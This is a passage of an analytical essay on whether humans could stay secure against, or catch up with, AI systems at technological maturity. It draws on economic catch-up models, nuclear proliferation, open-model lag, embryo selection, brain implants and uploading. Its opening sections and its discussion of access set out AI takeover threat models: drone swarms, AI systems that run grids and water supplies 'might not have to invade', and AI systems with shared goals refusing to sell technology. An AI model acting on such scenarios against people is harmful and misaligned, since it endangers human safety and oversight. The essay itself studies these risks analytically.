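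At short range, attackers can also use weapons that would never survive a journey between stars. Forethought estimates that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person alive would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, and that swarms currently cost much less to build than to defend against. People also need air, water and crops, so defenders have many weak points to protect. AI systems that already ran the power grid and the water supply might not have to invade.

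A legal title to a thousand star systems would be worth little to humans if they all still lived on one planet, where they would be easy to attack. As long as AI systems depend on data centres on Earth, people can easily attack those too. This gives humans some leverage, but only until enough AI systems have moved elsewhere.

### Fixed and growing gaps

If the gap has stopped moving and humans are above the threshold, they can stay above it indefinitely, even if AI systems are far ahead. At a capability ratio of 100, humans with 10% of all resources are safe if k is 999, but if k is 3 they need at least 97%. Humans below the threshold can't improve their position by waiting, so they would have to rely on retaliation, on making an attack unprofitable or on a treaty, perhaps one enforced by AI systems.

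If the gap in resources keeps growing, a high k mostly delays the point at which the weaker party falls below the threshold. Of the two owners who started with equal wealth, which then grew at 5% and 3% a year, the slower one falls below it after 55 years if k is 3, 230 years if k is 99 and 345 years if k is 999, assuming equal technique. Each tenfold increase in k adds only about 115 years. Protections that don't depend on relative wealth could last much longer. An attack that costs more than the prize would still leave the attacker worse off, however rich it becomes, and a defender that has covered every weak point may not need to match each increase in the attacker's spending.

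Intermediate values of k have their own disadvantages. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence is expensive and any wars are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and do little damage. Even so, humans could permanently lose everything in such a war.

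The threshold applies when everyone else attacks together, so even with k at 1, a small human side would not be helpless if its potential enemies were divided. Humans with 1% of all resources and equally good technique would match any one of 99 equal AI rivals if the other 98 stayed out of the fight.

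## How followers catch up when the leader stops advancing

Humans who had fallen below the threshold for safety could rise back above it by learning to do what AI systems do. Poor countries have often caught up with richer ones by copying them, though this sometimes fails. In a standard economic model, a follower closes the whole gap only if the leader stops advancing. The leading economies have never stopped for long, but AI systems would have to stop advancing at technological maturity.

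### The Nelson–Phelps model

Better-educated American farmers tended to adopt profitable new methods earlier than their neighbours. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, suggested that this was because educated farmers could read the technical journals and judge which ideas were promising. A less educated farmer would sensibly wait to see whether a method worked for somebody else. To build a theory of growth on this idea, they distinguished the best technology that anyone knows about, T, from the technology that a follower actually uses, A. In the more realistic of their two models, the follower closes a fixed fraction of the gap each year:

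yearly improvement in A = φ × (T − A)

The fraction φ rises with the follower's education. If T grows at a steady rate g, the follower eventually grows at g too and stays a constant proportion behind:

A / T = φ / (φ + g)

A wide gap gives the follower plenty to copy, so it improves faster than the leader until the gap has narrowed enough for their growth rates to match. With φ at 5%, the results are:

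| Leader's growth rate, g | Where the follower settles | Leader-to-follower ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 20% of the leader's level | 5 to 1 |
| 5% a year | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 2% a year | 71% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 to 1 |

When g is zero, the remaining gap halves about every 14 years. A follower that was at 20% when the leader stopped would be at 60% after 14 years, 80% after 28 and 90% after 42.

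A very large gap during rapid progress is therefore a poor guide to the gap that would remain afterwards. Genewein and colleagues estimated that AI algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, so g is about 110%. Followers with a φ of 5% would settle at only 4% of the frontier while it kept moving, a ratio of 23 to 1, but they would reach 90% of it within about 45 years after it stopped.

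### Followers who fall out of range

In the Nelson–Phelps model, a follower very far behind the leader improves implausibly fast. With a φ of 5%, a follower at a thousandth of the leader's level would reach about 50 times its starting level in its first year of copying. Real followers find distant technology harder to use. For example, a village without electricity gains little from the plans for a chip factory.

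Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared the model with a variant that allows for this difficulty. If we leave out the follower's own inventions, the variant is

yearly growth rate of A = φ × (1 − A/T)

Here the follower can never grow faster than φ, however much there is to copy. If the leader grows at 2% and φ is 5%, the follower settles at 60% of the leader's level. If the leader instead grows at 20%, the ratio of the follower's level to the leader's falls towards zero.

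Both versions still predict that the gap closes completely once the leader stops. They disagree about how long it takes:

| Follower's level when the leader stops | Years to reach 90%, Nelson–Phelps | Years to reach 90%, Benhabib–Spiegel variant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42 | 72 |
| 1% | 46 | 136 |
| 0.1% | 46 | 182 |

In the original model, the size of the gap at maturity hardly affects how long a follower takes to catch up. In the variant, a follower already far behind needs about three more years to catch up for each additional year the leader grows at 20%.

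The historical data favour the variant. Benhabib and Spiegel studied productivity in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 and estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind. They note that this is not a formal test, since they estimated the threshold from the same data. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years because Americans had become better educated, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. Followers can thus escape this trap, though the schooling they need depends partly on the leader's.

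### The record of poor countries

For most of the twentieth century, poor countries as a group did not catch up. In 1950 income per head in the United States was 17 times that in India, and by 1990 it was nearly 30 times. Then the trend reversed, and by 2017 the ratio was 9 to 1. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, found the same reversal across 124 countries. "Unconditional" means that poorer countries grew faster on average without any adjustment for their schools, governments or investment. In an earlier post for the Center for Global Development, *Everything You Know about Cross-Country Convergence Is (Now) Wrong*, the same economists found that 65% of the 43 countries with low incomes in 1990 had since grown faster than the average rich country.

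Developing countries catch up very slowly. Patel and colleagues calculate that, at the pace of 2000 to 2019, the average developing country would take about 170 years to close half the gap between its income and the level it is heading for. Earlier research that adjusted for differences such as schooling implied about 35 years. By either estimate, a φ of 5% is high for a whole country.

*Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) found that countries' incomes diverged at 0.5% a year from 1985 to 1995 and converged at 0.7% a year from 2005 to 2015. Growth sped up in most poorer countries and slowed in the richest quarter, the closest case on record to a leader that stops advancing. The Nelson–Phelps formula predicts that followers gain slightly from such a slowdown. With φ at 5%, a fall in the leader's growth from 2% to 1.5% would raise followers from 71% of the leader's level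 to 77%.

Not everyone accepts that a new era has begun. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that the recent convergence could be temporary, and economists who measure from 1960 still find none. According to the Global Development Institute, one measure of inequality between countries fell from about 0.60 in 1990 to 0.52 in 2015 and has been flat since. AlphaGalileo's *Global North-South income gap has widened dramatically* reports a study by Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan in which the gap grew by 170% to 270% after 1960. Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure. If one country's income rises from $1,000 to $10,000 while another's rises from $30,000 to $90,000, the ratio falls from 30 to 9 but the difference grows from $29,000 to $80,000. The ratio is the right measure of a capability gap, though the difference might matter more in some conflicts, as it does in Hirshleifer's second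 formula.

Income also depends on both how soon a country gets new technologies and how intensively it uses them, and the gaps between countries in these can move in opposite directions. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), traced the spread of technologies over two centuries. The delay before a new technology first reached poor countries shrank, but the difference in how intensively rich and poor countries used it grew. A country might get its first tractors soon after everyone else and still plough most of its fields with oxen. Humans at technological maturity could likewise have access to every technique AI systems use and still apply those techniques to only a small part of what they do.

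### South Korea and nuclear weapons

South Korea is one of the most successful followers in history. Its income per head was around a tenth of the American level in 1960 and is now roughly two-thirds. In 1983 Samsung entered the memory chip market with a design licensed from Micron, then a small American company. About ten years later, Samsung was the world's largest maker of memory chips, even though the leaders had been improving theirs as fast as they could. It had well-trained engineers, a foreign company willing to sell, and enough money to keep building factories through years of losses.

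Nuclear weapons spread much less widely, although the leaders stopped advancing in at least one respect. Nobody has exploded a more powerful bomb than the one the Soviet Union tested in 1961. With help from spies, the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964 and India in 1974. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in Asia, succeeded in 2006. Yet eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Many others could build them but have chosen not to, often because they signed a treaty or relied on an ally's arsenal for protection. The leading powers also restricted exports of the necessary materials, and Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981.

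A capability can stop advancing for decades without everyone acquiring it, because copying depends on what the leader permits as well as on what the follower can learn. But North Korea didn't have to match the United States to benefit, because its arsenal of perhaps a few dozen nuclear warheads is enough to make attacking it very dangerous.

Complicated weapons are harder to copy than a simple bomb. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) compares Germany, which quickly built battleships like Britain's before the First World War, with China, which has had much more trouble copying American stealth fighters, even with cyber espionage. A modern fighter has many parts that affect one another, and much of the knowledge of how to make them work together lies in the experience of engineers and suppliers, so spies can't get it by stealing files. With more time, a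 follower could gain the same experience by trial and error. But if AI systems designed machines far more intricate than a fighter, φ for the people trying to copy them might be tiny.

### Two blocs with advanced AI

Competition between countries over AI might not follow the pattern of earlier technologies, because an AI lead could help to produce a bigger AI lead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower that both have artificial general intelligence. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they deploy it and in hardware. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the technology gap changes according to

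yearly change in technology gap = λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

If λ is negative, the follower learns from the leader and the gap tends to close. A λ of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The β term represents learning by doing, since a bloc that uses AI more widely gets more data to improve it.

Even with a negative λ, the leader can pull away if better technology leads to wider use and wider use leads to better technology. While hardware is plentiful, this happens when the product of the strengths of those two effects exceeds the product of the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would otherwise close. In Sytsma's "development flywheel" scenario, the first product is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the second is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the gap grows. In the "scaling wall" scenario, the products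 are 0.005 and 0.0625, and the two blocs soon return to parity.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values and head starts of three months to two years. About a fifth of the runs converged. In about half, the leader became a hundred times richer than the follower within 20 years, and 96% of those runs had a positive λ. The rest diverged slowly, with the leader on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

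These shares are not probabilities, because the report drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which built a self-reinforcing lead into about five runs in eight. The differences between kinds of run are more informative. In one set of tests, the follower strongly restricted the leader's progress and access to hardware once the leader was five times richer. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases where λ was negative, but in only 12% of those where it was positive.

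At technological maturity, λ could no longer be positive, because AI would have no better AI left to build. Learning by doing (β) would stop for the same reason. With β at zero and λ negative, almost every combination of the other values in the report's ranges leads back to parity. This supports the closing path more strongly than the overall figure of one run in five suggests.

However, the result depends on the model's assumption that a hardware lead erodes by 10% to 37% a year, a range based on how long rivals take to build chip factories and data centres. If the leader already owned the best sources of energy and materials, rivals might lack the resources to build these facilities. Suppose that the hardware lead doesn't erode at all, hardware limits how much AI each bloc can use, and the leader reinvests its extra income at the report's "moderate" rate of 0.05. With identical technology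 on both sides, a hardware ratio of 10 to 1 would become 100 to 1 in about 14 years.

### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a present-day example of followers behind a fast-moving leader. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag on an index that combines several benchmarks. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Several flagship open models, including Kimi, were about two to six months behind at their release:

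| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Other estimates of the general lag are similar. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months.

A lag in time fits the simpler of Nelson and Phelps's two models, in which the follower uses whatever the leader had a fixed number of years earlier. The ratio between them then depends on how fast the leader is moving:

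leader-to-follower ratio = 2^(lag / leader's doubling time)

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the length doubled every three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 2.8. If closed models stopped improving, open models would catch up after 4.4 months.

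The true lag may be longer than these figures. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score earlier with models they keep private. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in hacking and computer security, which matter more in a conflict than most skills. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data but eight to ten on tests with private data. Developers can prepare for a public test, so the longer figure may be closer to the lag in real use. The lag could also grow if closed companies train their models directly on feedback from users, as Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests.

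Open models lag closed ones by months, which is very short compared with the decades that countries take to catch up. Both kinds of model run on similar chips and use similar methods, and anyone with enough hardware can run a perfect copy of a downloaded model without years of practice. This is encouraging for people who would rely on AI systems for their defence, because if the frontier stopped advancing, their systems could soon be about as good as anyone else's, provided that somebody kept publishing models. The short lag is much weaker evidence that people's own minds could catch up.

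### Humans as the followers

Countries that caught up had the same kind of brain as the leaders. A Korean engineer could learn everything that an American engineer knew, so T was within reach. If unaided human minds have a lower ceiling, H, the equation becomes

yearly improvement in A = φ × (H − A)

The follower now approaches H and stops there. If H is 1% of T, the gap freezes at 100 to 1, and better teaching or freer access only gets humans there sooner. For the gap to close completely, something has to raise H, such as enhancement or uploading. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, and evidence about countries can't settle it.

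The comparison works better for partial catch-up than for full parity. People can benefit from a technology without fully understanding it, just as most of us use phones we couldn't build. AI systems could also be more patient and better informed teachers than any foreign company, which would raise φ. But under the Benhabib–Spiegel variant, if AI advanced much faster than people could learn from it in the years before maturity, people might be so far behind when it stopped that catching up would take centuries.

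Access might be harder to get than it was for countries. Samsung needed only one willing seller, and companies in rich countries competed with one another, whereas AI systems that shared the same goals might all refuse to sell. But secrecy would be harder to maintain at maturity. A stolen AI model is out of date within months today, while a stolen design for the best possible computer would never be surpassed, so the leader would have to prevent every leak indefinitely.

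Stanford University's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2025), a review of emerging technologies, concludes that a country can prolong a technological monopoly but not keep it forever. It makes exceptions for very new technologies and for those that require a scale some countries lack the money or natural resources to reach. At maturity there would be no new technologies, so the first exception would no longer apply. The second might apply to most technologies, since resources would be the main thing left to compete for.

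Copying technology doesn't give followers the energy and matter they need to use it. South Korea had its own territory when it began to catch up, and nobody else could claim the land under its factories. Humans who had sold or lost most of their energy and matter before technological maturity might learn to build everything that AI systems build but lack the resources to build more than a little of it.

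## Enhancement and uploading as routes to parity

Good teachers and free access to technology can raise people only as far as H, the ceiling of an unaided human mind. To reach parity with AI, people would have to change their minds' underlying abilities. Parents could select embryos or edit their children's genes, and adults could connect their brains to computers. Engineers might also learn to upload people, which means running a copy of someone's brain as software, and then improve the copy. Uploading is much harder than selecting an embryo, but it could close much more of the gap, because an upload could share AI's advantages in speed, memory and copying, which no genetic change would match.

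### Embryo selection and gene editing

In IVF, doctors usually fertilise several eggs and transfer one embryo. Parents could have each embryo's genome read and pick the one with the highest predicted intelligence. The expected gain over a random pick is

gain = i × σ × r

Here σ is the spread in genetic potential among siblings, about 7.5 IQ points. The factor i depends only on the number of embryos, and is 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. The accuracy of the prediction, r, runs from 0 to 1. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), worked out what selection could achieve if geneticists could predict almost perfectly:

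| Selection | Average gain in IQ points | New rank of a child who would have been average |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 | 61st percentile |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | 78th percentile |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | 89th percentile |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 | 95th percentile |

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a later article in the genetics newsletter The Infinitesimal, estimates the gain from choosing among ten embryos at 6 points, about half the earlier estimate. This is an upper bound, because it assumes the best predictor that the usual kind of genetic study could produce.

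Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeated selection, in which a laboratory grows eggs and sperm from the chosen embryo's cells and uses them to create the next generation of embryos, without waiting for any embryo to become an adult. They estimated gains of up to 65 IQ points after five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos, and up to 130 after ten rounds. Nobody knows what an IQ of 230 would mean, since no test measures that high. By 2016 biologists had bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but doing the same safely in people is much harder.

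Gene editing could add variants that neither parent has. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited at a single gene to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most with tiny effects. If each edit added a tenth of an IQ point, a gain of 30 points would take 300 accurate edits to one embryo.

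These enhancements would improve only the quality of thought. Raising a whole population's average IQ by 6 points would make people with IQs above 145 about three and a half times as common, which might speed up science. But those people would still have slow nerves and small working memories, would take twenty years to grow up, and could not be copied. Adults alive today would not become more intelligent.

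### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records signals from neurons through electrodes, and software turns the signals into words or cursor movements. Elon Musk has said that the long-term purpose of his company Neuralink is to let people keep up with AI, because communicating with fingers is too slow.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that fingers are not the bottleneck. An advanced typist produces ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second. Other activities come out at similar rates:

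| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |

The figure of 10 bits a second is rough. The table lists speech at 39, but the calculation used for typing gives only 13 for an English narrator speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute. Even a fourfold difference is small compared with the 1.6 billion bits a second that the colour-sensing cells of one eye can transmit. The brain discards nearly all of that information before reaching a decision.

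The best brain implants are now approaching natural rates of communication. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a paralysed man who used one at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He averaged 56 words a minute, or about 4.7 bits a second, and kept a full-time job. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays Neuralink's report that one of its participants passed 10 bits a second with a cursor in his first week, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person with a mouse. Paradromics' *Think Fast* gives over 200 bits a second for a rival implant, but that is the device's capacity, not a speed anyone has reached in communicating through it. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first participant had spoken through the implant in real time, in her own words.

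Brain implants that restore communication are a huge gain for people who can't speak or move, but they are not evidence that an implant can take a healthy person far beyond ordinary speed. Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would serve him just as well.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why adding electrodes might help less and less. Extra electrodes reduce errors, but the user still has to form an intention and confirm that the decoded words match it. A sensitive enough device would also pick up words that the user was reading silently or had decided not to say. Jiang allows that the brain might form plans faster than behaviour reveals, since all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies.

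Putting skills into a brain is harder still. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and way of correcting mistakes, so the same pattern in another brain would not produce another pianist. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could one day write plain facts into a brain. If it could, people would remember more, but they might still be unable to relate more than a few facts at once.

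### Amdahl's law

A slow output can still be a valuable one. A judge who chooses between "guilty" and "not guilty" transmits a single bit. The cost of keeping a slow human in a process depends on how much of the work has to wait for that human, and computer designers have a formula for this, named after the engineer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction h of a task's original time needs a person, and machines do the rest s times faster, then

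overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share that needs a person | Machines 10 times faster | Machines 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

Suppose that designing a power station takes 100 days, ten of them spent on human decisions. Even if machines did everything else instantly, the design would still take ten days. An AI system that did the whole job, including the decisions, a thousand times faster would finish in 2.4 hours.

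An interface that doubled the speed of the human part of the work would cut it from ten days to five. Delegating more to AI would help more, since people who kept only a thousandth of the work could finish up to 1,000 times faster. But someone who contributes so little is in much the same position as a shareholder whose company is run by AI managers. The partnership may be very capable while the person has little idea what it is doing.

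### Scanning a brain

Whole brain emulation would replace the slow biological brain with a computer model. Technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice, destroying the brain in the process. Software would trace the neurons and their connections. Engineers would then build a model with the same wiring, connect it to a real or simulated body, and run it. The model must reproduce the brain's internal steps at some chosen level of detail, not just the person's behaviour.

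According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), researchers had complete wiring diagrams for a roundworm and for adult fruit flies by September 2025. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covered a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses (the connections between neurons). The largest human sample was also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a human brain, and reviewers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

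Experts took more than 3.5 hours to check each of those human neurons. At that rate, checking all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million working years. An AI system called PATHFINDER reportedly made checking 84 times faster on high-quality images of brain tissue, and the same speedup for a whole human brain would reduce the total to under two million working years. The full cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original roundworm project to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill at least two billion terabytes.

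Larger factories and better AI could solve problems of this kind, but a wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines how each neuron behaves, such as the types of receptor at its synapses. Researchers can learn some of this by recording living neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record each neuron in a human brain separately. Engineers would have to infer behaviour from structure, using rules learned from worms, flies and fish. The size of a synapse in one part of the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, which gives some reason for hope. But nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation can safely omit.

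### The computing an emulation needs

The hardware needed to emulate a human brain is uncertain because the level of detail required is uncertain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) gave estimates from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for real-time emulation, depending on how finely the model copies the brain. The table converts some of these estimates into electrical power, first for today's chips at 10^13 operations per joule and then for an ideal irreversible computer at Landauer's limit.

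| What the model reproduces | FLOP/s | Power on today's chips | Power at Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 100 watts | 0.03 milliwatts |
| Individual neurons' spikes | 10^18 | 100 kilowatts | 0.03 watts |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 1 gigawatt | 290 watts |
| Cell chemistry | 10^25 | 1 terawatt | 290 kilowatts |
| The arrangement of protein complexes | 10^30 | 100,000 terawatts | 29 gigawatts |

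In an informal poll, most participants in the workshop behind the 2008 study thought that emulating a brain would require modelling it at a level of detail somewhere in the range from the spikes of neurons to the chemistry inside cells.

Brain models with as many neurons as a human brain already exist. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one with 86 billion neurons that ran on 14,012 graphics chips, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. Its builders estimated the connections from medical brain scans, which can't show individual synapses, so it did not emulate any particular person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues' reference design for a moderately detailed human emulation would need a computing cluster close in size to the largest used for AI. That design leaves out lasting changes in synapses, so the emulation could not form new memories.

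The speed of the links between chips may be a bigger obstacle than processing power, because a brain model exchanges signals constantly. Processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while link speed has grown only 1.4-fold. Software that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives could reduce the computing needed by a few orders of magnitude.

A successful upload would gain several of the advantages that Genewein and colleagues list for digital minds. It could run faster on better hardware, move between machines, keep backups and copy itself with its memories intact. At a thousand times normal speed, it would experience a year in under nine hours. But its quality of thought and working memory would stay the same, and two copies that had lived apart for a month might have no way to merge what they had learned.

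An unmodified upload could still be very far from parity. Suppose that it needs 10^22 FLOP/s, while an AI system can do the same work as well and as fast with Carlsmith's figure of 10^15. The AI system could then do ten million times as much work on the same hardware, and the capability gap would be that large even though neither mind is cleverer. Uploading would allow the mind to run faster and be copied, but would make it less energy-efficient, since at Landauer's limit the upload would use 290 watts, compared with 20 for the original brain.

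### Improving the copy

Engineers might be able to remove much of that inefficiency. Once they understood what a group of simulated neurons was doing, they could replace it with a simpler program that did the same job. They could also connect the upload directly to a calculator or a database, or enlarge its working memory. Experiments would be much easier than with a living brain, because an upload could save a copy of itself, change something, test the result and return to the copy if the change failed.

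Trial and error could work even if engineers understood little about how the brain works. If they made a thousand slightly different versions of an upload and kept the best, the average gain would be 3.24 standard deviations, the same as with a thousand embryos and a perfect predictor. Each round might take days instead of a generation. This assumes that small changes to a brain often improve it, which may be false of something so intricate. The 999 rejected versions might also be conscious people with a claim not to be deleted.

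Modification is the only route that could improve speed, memory, copying and quality of thought together, but it is also the furthest off. In 2025 the most complete working brain models were of animals like the fruit fly, and they could predict the circuits for feeding and grooming.

### Can a human design keep up?

Even if engineers could improve uploads as much as they liked, there is a simple argument that uploads would at best tie with AI. An engineer free to build any mind could build every mind that can be made by starting from a human brain, so the best unrestricted design must be at least as good as the best human-derived one. The important question is how large the difference would be at technological maturity.

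The philosopher David Chalmers was fairly hopeful in *The Singularity* (2010). He described four possible futures for people in a world with superhuman AI: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He favoured integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, and thought that matching machines' speed and capacity would probably require giving up the biological brain entirely, perhaps piece by piece. He also argued that most ways of building AI can be refined to produce something smarter, but a better emulation is only a closer match to a human. Making an emulation more capable than that requires faster hardware, more copies or changes to the mind.

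Bostrom was more pessimistic in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). An upload in a competitive economy has no need to do its own arithmetic if it can rent a specialised module that does it better, and the same goes for language, planning and most other abilities. The most productive arrangement might eventually be a network of these modules that contains nothing like a human mind, and uploads that stayed whole would lose business to it. On this view, a human-derived mind can keep up only by replacing its human faculties with such modules.

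The economist Robin Hanson makes the best case for the human design. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy run by emulations, or "ems", which he expected to arrive before other software could match people at every kind of task. He thinks the brain's software is very good but so tangled that engineers could make only minor improvements to it. In the essay *A Tangled Task Future*, he argues that machines first take over jobs they can do in isolation, while humanlike minds last longest in jobs closely connected to many others, such as management and law.

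The predicted order of events now looks wrong, because AI has advanced far faster than emulation. Hanson's argument that engineers will struggle to equal the good software evolution produced could still be right for a while. It is weaker at technological maturity, when designers have had as long as they need to understand the brain and copy whatever is good in it. If the brain is also too tangled to improve much, designers could build its best features into AI systems, while uploads would still depend on the rest of it.

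A different argument supports Chalmers. Zheng and Meister estimate that everything a person learns in a hundred years, plus the whole genome, comes to about 5 gigabytes. This assumes that people learn at no more than about 10 bits a second, though unconscious learning might be faster. If the estimate is roughly right, the information that distinguishes one person from another is tiny by the standards of a mature civilisation, and a freely designed mind could carry one person's memories and character with almost no loss of efficiency. Such a mind would come very close to parity, though it might not be the same person or count as a human party to an agreement.

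The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much of the original person an upload must keep. Bostrom is probably right that an upload falls behind AI if it must keep the brain's mechanisms, but the handicap could be small if memories, values and a sense of continuity are enough.

### Which comes first

AI is far ahead of all of these routes. Genewein and colleagues report that AI recently generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and that it found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted fixes for them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

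AI could speed up this research. Brain mapping already relies on AI to trace neurons, and millions of AIs doing research might achieve in a few years what 500 people could not in centuries. But Genewein and colleagues warn against taking for granted that a superintelligence could upload human brains. Relying on AI for the research also gives AI systems some control over whether and when people catch up.

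Research into uploading could temporarily widen the gap it is meant to close, because it can also help AI developers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that work towards emulation might first yield a partial understanding of the brain, which engineers could use to build new kinds of AI before anyone could faithfully copy a person.

### Who gets enhanced, and who can afford to run

Embryo selection would reach the children of parents who use IVF and can pay for the tests. Implants that require brain surgery will probably go to paralysed people long before healthy ones. Uploading might start with a few people because at one cent per neuron, a scan would cost $860 million, and at a thousandth of a cent it would still cost $860,000.

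Copying makes this unevenness worse. Employers who could hire any number of copies of the best available worker would have little reason to hire anyone else. Hanson expected most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. Large numbers of uploads could reach parity with AI while nearly everyone now alive remained as far behind as before.

People who did upload would need computers to live on. Roughly,

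number of copies × speed = computing power they can afford / computing power one upload needs in real time

An uploaded person with a thousand times the minimum hardware needed to run at normal speed could run a thousand copies at that speed, or ten copies at a hundred times that speed. With a hundredth of the minimum, the person would experience less than 15 minutes each day. If AI systems could do the same work with a ten-millionth of the hardware, competition would push an upload's wages down to about a ten-millionth of its running costs, and it would have to live off property or transfers. Improving the upload's design would reduce those running costs.

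## Whether people who reach parity still count as human stakeholders

An upload could match an AI system if engineers improved it enough. Whether this would help close the gap between humans and AI depends on whether the upload still counts as human. Suppose that the gap is 100 to 1 and that a million of the world's ten billion people upload and reach parity. If they still count as human, average human capability rises by 1%, and the gap falls to about 99 to 1. If each of them then runs as a thousand copies and every copy counts, the average rises tenfold and the gap falls to about 10 to 1, although unmodified people have gained nothing in either case.

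AI systems might also be stakeholders, so modified people's interests could matter whether or not they were still human. But an agreement with "humanity" would reserve some land, votes and protections for humans, and somebody would have to decide whether modified people were entitled to them.

### Three tests

Under a continuity test, a mind counts as a human stakeholder if it continues the life of a particular human. Under a values test, it counts if it cares about the kinds of things people care about, such as friendship, family and freedom, whatever its history. Under a representation test, it counts if people who stay unmodified can rely on it to protect their interests, either because it has the same needs or because it is accountable to them, as a member of parliament is to voters.

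An unmodified person automatically passes the continuity test and usually passes the other two, though a misanthrope might fail the values test and a dictator might fail the representation test. The harder cases are a faithful upload, an upload running as a thousand copies, and an upload that engineers have almost completely rewritten.

### Does a person survive uploading?

In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Derek Parfit imagines a machine that destroys a traveller's body while recording the state of every cell. A second machine, on Mars, builds a replica with all the traveller's memories and even the same shaving cut. Some readers think the traveller has arrived on Mars, and others think the traveller has died. Parfit then imagines a newer scanner that leaves the original alive but with a fatally damaged heart. The dying original talks to the replica by video, and they are plainly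 two people. Parfit still concludes that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

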